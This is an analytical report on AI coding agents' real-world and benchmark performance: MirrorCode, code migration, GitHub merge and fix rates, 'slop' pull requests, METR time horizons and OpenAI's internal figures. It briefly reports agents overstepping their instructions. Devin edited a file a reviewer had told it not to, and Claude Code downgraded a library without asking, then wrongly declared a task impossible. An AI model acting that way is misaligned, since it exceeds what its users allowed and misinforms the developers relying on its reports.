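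The eighth project, HI.SIM, needed essentially no human help after the first prompt. The sample can't show how often this happens, because the groups volunteered finished projects. Nobody independently reproduced all their results, and two of the lead authors work at OpenAI, which sells coding agents.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour alone

In June 2026 Epoch AI and METR released *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce a program's behavior without seeing its code. Its 25 target programs include file utilities, interpreters for small programming languages and cryptography tools. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input. It has no internet access or human help.

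To solve the task, the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can score itself on most of these tests as often as it likes, but Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average, so the agent can't succeed by storing the right answers.

The best-documented success is gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates, so they didn't count as solved under the strict rule that every test must pass.

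The largest program a model has rebuilt appears to be pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Both could be true if the rebuilt pkl, like gotree, came very close to a perfect score. The 19-day run in that headline was one of the longest and cost $2,600, but Epoch AI doesn't say whether it succeeded.

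At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.5 reached 44%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%, and only simpler programs. At least one attempt passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and at least one passed over 99% of the tests for four more. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Developers have released several stronger models since then.

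Because the programs are open source, the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation can't explain all the successes, though it may have helped. Agents also failed on some programs they seemed to remember.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter raised a different objection, that many of these programs are collections of separate functions with little overall design. An agent can rebuild such a program one piece at a time. This description fits gotree, with its 40-odd commands, better than pkl, where the parts of the language have to work together.

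### Translating a program with its code in view

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests how well agents translate programs when they can read the code. The agent has to translate each of 30 open-source programs into four other languages, and 10 programs in COBOL, an old business language, into Java. Hidden tests then check the new version's behaviour.

On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first, passing 69.8% of hidden tests. Gemini 4 Argon passed 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra passed 67.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average attempt took 3 hours 20 minutes and cost about $76.

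Translations that passed every test were rare. When Vals AI wrote its analysis, before Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon joined the ranking, only Claude Fable 5 had produced any, in 6 of the 120 translations between modern languages. GPT-6 Astra had passed at least half the tests in 89 of the 120, but not all the tests in any of them.

These results look much worse than those on MirrorCode, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 perfectly rebuilt 56% of the MirrorCode programs without seeing their code. For Vals AI, it could see the code it was translating, but its translations passed only 43.9% of the hidden tests. Differences between the programs may explain part of the gap. The number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) could explain more of it. Opus 4.7 used about 64 million tokens per translation, while MirrorCode allowed a billion or more per attempt.

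Another likely reason is feedback. An agent in MirrorCode can see which example tests its code fails and keep working until it passes them. Vals AI describes no such practice tests, so its agents have to decide what to check. Some of Vals AI's tests may also have been faulty, since the company has replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of feedback directly by giving agents the same translations with and without practice tests.

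### Why an old business system is harder

In principle, a team can use any old system as its own reference by running it to see what it does. This is unusually easy in MirrorCode because the programs take text in and put text out, and they run in a sealed environment where an agent can try thousands of inputs without harming anyone. SkyWalking's rule expressions were similarly easy to test, since the maintainer could run them through both engines in bulk.

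A payroll or insurance system is much harder to compare this way. Its response to an input may depend on years of stored records, the date, and other companies' systems that a test can't safely contact. For example, running the old program on an empty database wouldn't have shown the full list of protected codes that an agent missed in the case described earlier. The system's most important outputs may also be payments or database entries that never appear on a screen.

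Vals AI's COBOL tasks include some of these difficulties, such as stored data and jobs that process records in batches. We calculate from the published weights that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 70% of those tests too, so the old language doesn't seem to be a special obstacle. But the tasks used open-source programs and systems that Vals AI had built for the benchmark. A real insurer's program would contain exceptions added over decades, perhaps with nobody left who remembers the reasons for them.

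Before a team lets an agent change the code, it can build part of the missing reference for how the old system behaves by recording real requests, along with the system's answers and database changes. It can then replay those requests on the new version and compare the results. An agent can write the recording and replay tools. Someone who knows the business still has to make sure the recordings include unusual cases, such as the month-end run or a customer with two policies, and decide which of the old system's quirks the new one must keep.

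## What happens to agents' changes in live open-source projects?

Open-source projects merged most of the changes that agents submitted in 2025, and few of the merged changes needed a fix within a month. Maintainers merged 84% of the pull requests in a small study of Claude Code and 77% in a larger study of five agents. But someone had often steered the agent or edited its work first, so these figures don't measure how often agents succeed without help. In 2026, maintainers of some projects also received a growing number of changes that they dismissed as AI-generated junk, and they rejected nearly all of these.

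### What the public record leaves out

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). About 87% of them come from Codex, so averages over the whole dataset mostly reflect Codex.

AIDev identifies agents' work by marks such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude. If a developer pastes an agent's code into an ordinary pull request, the change has no such mark, and AIDev counts it as human work.

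The record also starts only when someone opens the pull request. Suppose a developer at the web shop asks an agent to fix the tax calculation, throws away three bad attempts, corrects the refund file in the fourth by hand, and submits the result. If the maintainer merges it, the record shows one agent pull request and a 100% success rate, although the agent never produced a complete fix by itself.

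*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked who wrote the code in 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. The agent made every substantive change in 67% of them. A person wrote part of the code in 22% and all of it in 6%. The history of the other 5% was unclear. The check covered only who wrote the code, so it misses any instructions people gave the agent.

Agents also differ in how much their work is filtered before submission. A Codex user normally reviews the result before opening a pull request, whereas Devin opens its own. A bad attempt by Devin is therefore more likely to count as a rejection than one by Codex, which the user can discard without opening a pull request.

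### The same developers with and without Claude Code

The 84% for Claude Code, cited earlier, comes from Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched GitHub for pull requests whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", from the product's release in late February 2025 to the end of April. They compared 567 of these, from 157 projects, with 567 pull requests that the same people had submitted to the same projects without the agent. We calculated the last row from the other two:

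| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Needed no revision, among those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without revision, among all submitted | 46% | 53% |

The comparison is more informative than the 84%, because a trusted contributor might get most changes merged with any tool. The same people had a slightly smaller share of their changes merged when they used the agent than when they didn't. Merged changes that needed revision took a similar amount of rework with or without the agent.

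The two sets of changes differed, however. Of the merged changes that the researchers classified, 19% of the agent's included tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and refactoring was also more common in the agent's. Among the agent's pull requests that were revised, 45% needed bug fixes, the most common type of revision. Even the unrevised ones may have had plenty of human help, since the study counts only revisions made after the pull request was opened.

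### Merge rates depend on the project

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, analysed 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 7,293 of the 9,428 pull requests opened by agents (77%), compared with about 85% of those opened by humans.

Some projects merge nearly everything, so an agent's rate depends on where people use it. The researchers therefore also estimated how often each agent's changes would be merged in an average project. We calculated the raw rates from their counts:

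| Agent | Pull requests | Raw merge rate | Estimate for an average project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% | 84% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69% | 60% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% | 64% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% | 43% |

Codex leads on the raw figures but drops 16 points after the adjustment, which suggests that many of its pull requests went to projects that accept most pull requests. Claude Code's lead in the last column could be due to chance. The adjustment can't correct for bad attempts that people discarded without submitting.

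*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, likewise found that a project's history of merging agents' work helped more in predicting whether a fix would be merged than any set of measurements of the fix itself.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two cases in which whether a change was merged is a poor measure of the agent's work. In the instructor project, a reviewer told Devin not to edit a certain file, then had to follow up to get the edit undone. Maintainers eventually merged the change, so it counts as a success. In the Kiln project, a developer closed an unfinished Codex change after about five weeks, writing that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". That change counts as a failure, although Codex may have done much of the work.

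### Routine work gets merged most often

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, looked at 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev on which someone other than the creator had commented or left a review. Maintainers merged 69% of them overall:

| Kind of work | Merged |
|---|---|
| Chores | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
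| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Typo fixes and changes to the scripts that run automatic checks were merged more often than new functions. Documentation was the agents' most common type of work, which raises their overall merge rate.

The lower rate for features doesn't prove that agents are especially bad at them. Maintainers may review new features more critically than documentation, and Pinna and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison.

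The percentages vary a lot between studies. Copilot's average acceptance rate is 68% in this sample but 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Another analysis of AIDev, which *VeeReview* cites, found that maintainers rejected 46% of agents' fixes, compared with 34% here. The ranking of the kinds of work is more reliable, since both studies that compared them found that documentation was accepted more often than features and fixes.

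### What merges and rejections tell us about the code

A merge doesn't always mean that someone checked the change carefully. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Someone may have read the code without leaving a comment, but merges are still much weaker evidence than METR's study, in which maintainers had to judge every patch.

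*Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 performance fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine either made no significant difference to the program's speed or made it slower. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether a fix worked. Nearly half the fixes changed what the program did on inputs their tests didn't cover.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the build or tests failed. Even a correct fix can be rejected if someone else has already fixed the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study, in which only 36% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

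### Fixes in the month after a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied how often projects had to repair a change soon after merging it. They started with 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people, all in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

For each merged change, the researchers looked for pull requests labelled as fixes that the same project merged within the next 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. Many of these would be unrelated repairs, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each one fixed a problem that the original change had introduced. A researcher checked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that 90% of its judgments were correct, both for agents' changes and for people's.

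The main comparison includes only pull requests merged in the same period and followed for a full 30 days, so it covers fewer than the headline totals. Of the 2,012 merged pull requests from agents, 74 (3.7%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of the 4,063 (2.3%) from people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

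Agents did worse, but the difference was between one and two extra fixes per hundred merges. The true numbers are probably higher for both groups, since the method misses repairs made after 30 days or in other files. The researchers also didn't match the changes by kind of work, so agents may have had tasks that were more or less likely to need a repair.

### Why 1.62 times the odds isn't 1.62 times the probability

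The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If half of people's merges needed a fix, the odds would be 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. Agents' odds would be 1.62, which is a probability of 1.62 ÷ 2.62, or 62%. That is only 1.24 times as high as 50%. It could not be 1.62 times as high, as the table shows for some other starting points:

| Chance that a human merge needs a fix | Chance for an agent at 1.62 times the odds | Ratio of the two chances |
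|---|---|---|
| 2.34% | 3.74% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 28.8% | 1.44 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 1.24 |
| 80% | 86.6% | 1.08 |

The first row uses the rate for people in the study. When an event is this rare, its odds and probability are almost the same number, because the chance that it doesn't happen is close to 1. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also calculated the ratio of probabilities directly and got 1.59, so reading the odds ratio of 1.62 as "about 1.6 times as likely" is nearly correct here. That reading would be badly wrong for a common event such as getting merged.

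### Who makes the fixes

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged changes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. People opened 89% of the fixes to humans' merged changes.

The data don't show whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes. "The same agent" means only the same product, such as Copilot. A user may have found the fault, worked out the cause and told Copilot exactly what to change, and the record would be the same as if the agent had found the problem by itself.

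Agents' merged changes tended to need fixes more often when they had more commits. Between two changes in the same project that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A change that takes many rounds of work before the merge may therefore deserve a closer look.

### Other measures of faulty changes

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no sign that agents' changes cause more bugs than people's. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people, drawn from the same projects and periods. To identify bugs, they searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "bug" in the message and traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible.

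The two results conflict, and neither method is clearly better. A search for "fix" also finds commits that correct a typo or reformat a file, which makes any real difference between the groups harder to see. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had each candidate checked, but their comparison rests on only 169 merges that needed a fix.

A third measure is how often projects undo a change entirely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often as people's. The revert rates for the other three agents were no different from the human rate.

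Codex did best on this measure, but in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study it had the highest share of merges that needed a verified fix, at 5.5%. Perhaps its changes were often worth keeping but needed a correction. The two studies also used different projects.

These results suggest that agents' merged changes in 2025 were at worst slightly more likely to need repair than people's. They don't show how much harm the faults did, because a project can repair a merged change before releasing it to users.

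### How long agents' code lasts

If agents write throwaway code, developers will soon have to rewrite it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 projects. They recorded whether anyone had changed or deleted each line by the end of 2025, at least five months after the merge.

By then, developers had modified 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. At any given time after the merge, a line that was still intact was about 17% less likely to be changed if an agent had written it than if a person had written it in the same project, although there was no difference in the first two weeks.

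These figures give every pull request the same weight, regardless of length. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an invented project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in their actual data, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

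The same researchers then tested how much such choices matter. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying how they tracked lines, which files they included and what they compared. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer in almost every version, though the size of the difference varied.

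The researchers found no reliable evidence that Devin's code was modified sooner than people's. Its code seemed to be modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when every line counted as independent evidence. But a single commit often changes many lines at once, so the lines aren't independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only three comparisons still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

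Other studies' findings also conflict. Rahman and colleagues review one study that found that human-written lines last longer than those written by any agent it examined. Another found that human and agent code had similar survival, but that agents' code received more bug fixes.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, since code can last because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Rahman and colleagues looked for hidden defects by checking why developers had modified the code. Bug fixes made up 36% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 33% of those that changed people's lines, so they saw no sign that faults in agents' code were taking longer to surface.

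They also found that people make most of the later changes to agents' code. This is consistent with the other study, where agents opened 70% of the fixes, because most code changes don't repair a recent mistake. Developers also extend code, reorganise it and adapt it to new requirements.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Developers use "AI slop" to mean low-quality AI-generated work submitted with little care. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with "slop", "ai spam" or a similar term in the title or label. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

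The monthly number of labeled changes rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level through July, the last month in the study. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 changes (0.6%). They usually apply the label to work they are about to reject, so a low merge rate was almost inevitable and doesn't show how often maintainers merge agents' changes in general.

Most of these pull requests looked ordinary. The typical one had a single commit and changed two files and 37 lines, and two-thirds were linked to an existing issue. Half of those that maintainers rejected were closed within about six and a half hours. Most people who submitted these pull requests had submitted only one.

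Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the pull requests. In 141 cases they cited a breach of the project's rules on AI, and in 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated. They said the fix was incorrect in 64 cases and that the code didn't build in 42. Others duplicated an open pull request or tried to fix a problem that could never occur. Much of this work failed because nobody had found out what the project needed, so better code wouldn't have helped.

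The true number of such submissions is probably much higher, because many projects close bad pull requests without using these terms, and some delete them. But part of the increase may come from the word "slop" catching on, and maintainers may sometimes apply it to work a beginner wrote without AI. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and a Python tool called Click, received 42% of the flagged pull requests, while half of the affected projects received fewer than five each.

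### How high merge rates and floods of rejected work can both be real

An average over many projects can hide what happens in one of them. Imagine nine projects whose own developers use agents, and a tenth that is popular with strangers:

| | Agent pull requests | Merged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine projects, used by their own developers | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| One project, with changes from strangers | 100 | 1 | 1% |
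| All ten | 1,000 | 811 | 81% |

Pooling the data from all the projects would show that maintainers merge 81% of agents' changes, even though the tenth project's maintainers reject 99 out of every 100.

The real studies also cover different periods and identify AI-written work differently. AIDev ends in August 2025, before most of the flagged pull requests existed. Only 14% of those disclosed AI use at the start, so a search for the marks agents leave might have missed many of them anyway.

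*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this split between regular contributors and strangers. The paper used trends from 2023 and 2024 to predict pull request numbers and merge rates for 294 large projects in 2025. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted. Among people who submitted only one pull request to a project, the merge rate was 18% lower than predicted (by our calculation, roughly 41% instead of 50%). Among regular contributors, it was only 3.5% lower.

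This study didn't identify which changes came from AI, and it had no unaffected projects for comparison, so other events in 2025 may have contributed. But we would expect this pattern if agents let people who don't know a project produce changes that look plausible. Regular contributors can recognise a bad result and discard it before submitting, while newcomers often can't.

Some projects now require contributors to supply that knowledge. Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must understand the code they submit and disclose any use of AI. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software, and 67% said their project would likely require contributors to show that they understand a change before accepting it. Under such a rule, a newcomer can still use an agent to write the code but must learn enough about the project to explain it.

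## How do agents perform on a company's own software?

In October 2026, coding agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without anyone stepping in. These seem to be the most useful public figures on agents working with a company's private code, but they come from AI research at a firm that builds agents. Detailed accounts from ordinary businesses are rare. In one of the fullest, an agent wrote most of the code, but a developer had to choose the design and catch serious mistakes.

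### What private software adds

A model's training data probably includes many copies of Django's source code and years of public discussion about it, but usually none of a company's private code. If the web shop from earlier had its own library for handling payments, an agent would have to learn how that library works from the source code in each session.

Private systems also tend to depend more on knowledge that only the staff have, such as unwritten rules and the reasons that engineers in one study had to ask colleagues about. They are often harder to test, too. Testing a payment system may require a bank's test server, customer records that the agent isn't allowed to read, or several other services running at once. One developer whose product needs an elaborate test setup could afford only one copy, and two agents working in it interfered with each other. The developer estimated that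 an agent loses about 90% of its usefulness without the setup.

Unfamiliar code isn't always a serious obstacle, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how its researchers use agents, says agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's in-house research systems. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Those systems presumably produce plenty of logs and error messages, which help agents diagnose problems.

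### Private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI once recommended but no longer does, tests the effect of private code more directly. Besides the 731 public tasks, it includes 276 that its developer, Scale AI, made from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes the scores on these private tasks but not the code.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved about 23% and 15%. There are so few private tasks that the gap for Claude Opus 4.1 could be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-5 is probably real.

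The cause is less clear. The models may have seen some of the public projects in training, or the startups' tasks may have been harder. Both models are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today. Scores on the public tasks have since risen considerably, but many of those tasks are faulty, and outsiders can't check whether the private ones are better. Startups' code is also likely to be newer and tidier than a bank's.

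### How METR measures the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of the people who succeeded, and for the rest it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

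An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

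METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. With k set to 0.9 for illustration, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 68% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

The 80% horizon on this curve is about half an hour, less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Someone who needs dependable results should therefore plan around tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

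The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

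### Horizons have outgrown the tasks

Time horizons grew so quickly that METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

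METR published an update in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical variation between people, would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

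Agents did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of the work on business software can be tested only in part and also calls for judgment. For example, a test can check whether an invoice adds up, but someone has to judge whether the new code belongs in the billing service.

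### A newcomer's two hours

METR warns that its human times come from contractors who have never seen the code before and get the same instructions as the agent. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who knows the project might need much less time.

The alternative to using an agent on a company's own software is usually someone who already knows the code. In a small test on METR's own repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve the same issues.

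Suppose the engineer who wrote the shop's tax code could merge its two calculations in ten minutes, while a contractor would need two hours, mostly to find and understand the files. METR would count this as a two-hour task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance of completing a job that would take the shop's engineer ten minutes.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

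### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

OpenAI sorts its researchers' requests by how long it estimates a person would need. Its November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

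| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures overstate how much the agents improved if researchers learned to pick more suitable tasks, and understate it if they started to hand over harder ones.

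Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and delivering the results to users. Writing that code is much closer to maintaining production software than monitoring training runs is.

The 25% excludes any coding task that an agent finished after a person corrected it, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by saying that agents failed 75% of these tasks. According to OpenAI's September post, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. Those hours are estimates of how long a person would need, although Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took.

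An intervention could be a one-word answer or an hour of debugging, and the published figures don't separate the two. For the September post, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If vague requests were more likely to have uncertain outcomes, the remaining tasks would be clearer than the typical request.

Few companies can copy OpenAI's conditions. Its researchers know the agents unusually well, and the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. OpenAI also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing progress, but it probably would not have published the 25% figure if it only wanted to advertise.

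OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the lower figures for shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction, while those figures include only work done without intervention.

Google was more guarded in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name. It concluded that AI had not significantly sped up AI research and development from end to end, though models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

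### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from these internal records that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Benchmarks imply lengths 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

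Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his estimate of the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they use the benchmark estimate for each company's own model. They imply benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

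The 12-minute estimate looks plausible. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. (This places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.) The same curve reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes, so the choice of 80% greatly affects the result. If the benchmark curve were as steep as GPT-5's in the table, the gap would be about 24-fold at 80% but only about 14-fold at 50%.

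The choice of success rate also affects how fast agents seem to improve. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts predicted. Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives horizons of 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Even so, OpenAI's figures are consistent with both the slow growth Naam describes and rapid progress on longer tasks.

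The two measurements behind the 33-fold gap differ in at least three ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that agents are much worse at real work than on benchmarks.

METR measures how long newcomers to the code take. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, without saying how well that person knows the code. If it means one of its own researchers, familiarity with the code could explain most of the 33-fold difference, because contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting for that would leave a difference of about two to seven times. If OpenAI's estimates also assume a newcomer, this explanation fails.

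**What counts as success.** People have completed most of METR's tasks, so we know those are possible. Some of the requests in OpenAI's figures may be impossible, or the researcher may lose interest halfway through. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI also counts any intervention against the agent, even if the researcher only wanted to add something. METR's agents work alone on a fixed request.

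Naam estimates these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, because METR did not measure them directly. Models with similar scores on the index can perform very differently at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

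Naam is right that a company shouldn't expect an agent with a six-hour benchmark horizon to complete six-hour jobs from its own backlog. The 80% standard is also sensible when a mistake is serious or hard to notice. But the ratio of 33 reflects differences in tasks, people and scoring as well as any real weakness in the agents, so it can't be used to measure how much worse they are at real work. In a better test, a company's own engineers would record how long a sample of real requests takes, then give those requests unchanged to an agent and judge the results.

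### A month of work on one commercial product

Averages like these don't show what goes wrong. In January 2026, the developer of a small online learning platform used Claude Code to add about 50,000 lines to a codebase of about 100,000. The developer had more than 15 years of experience, had built the platform over three years, and proofread all the changes. Four of the jobs show where the agent needed that experience.

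The first task was to let the platform store files with Google as well as with its existing provider, keeping them encrypted with keys that the platform supplied. Fast, thorough tests already covered the storage code, so the agent could check its own work. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, worked for about 30 minutes and declared the job impossible. It had also switched to an older version of a software library without asking.

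This happened because Google expected different names for the encryption settings, and the existing library offered no way to change them. The developer told the agent to put the storage code behind a small interface with two versions, one for each provider. The agent did this almost instantly but couldn't work out how to sign requests to Google. Codex failed at the same step, and ChatGPT agreed that Google didn't support the encryption.

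The next day, the developer asked for a simpler version without encryption, which worked. The developer still suspected that encryption was possible and asked the agent to add it to the working version, which took only a few small changes. The whole job took a day, compared with an estimated week by hand, or under an hour with an agent and prior knowledge of Google's service. Clear requirements and good tests had not been enough, and the missing knowledge was about an outside service, not the platform's own code.

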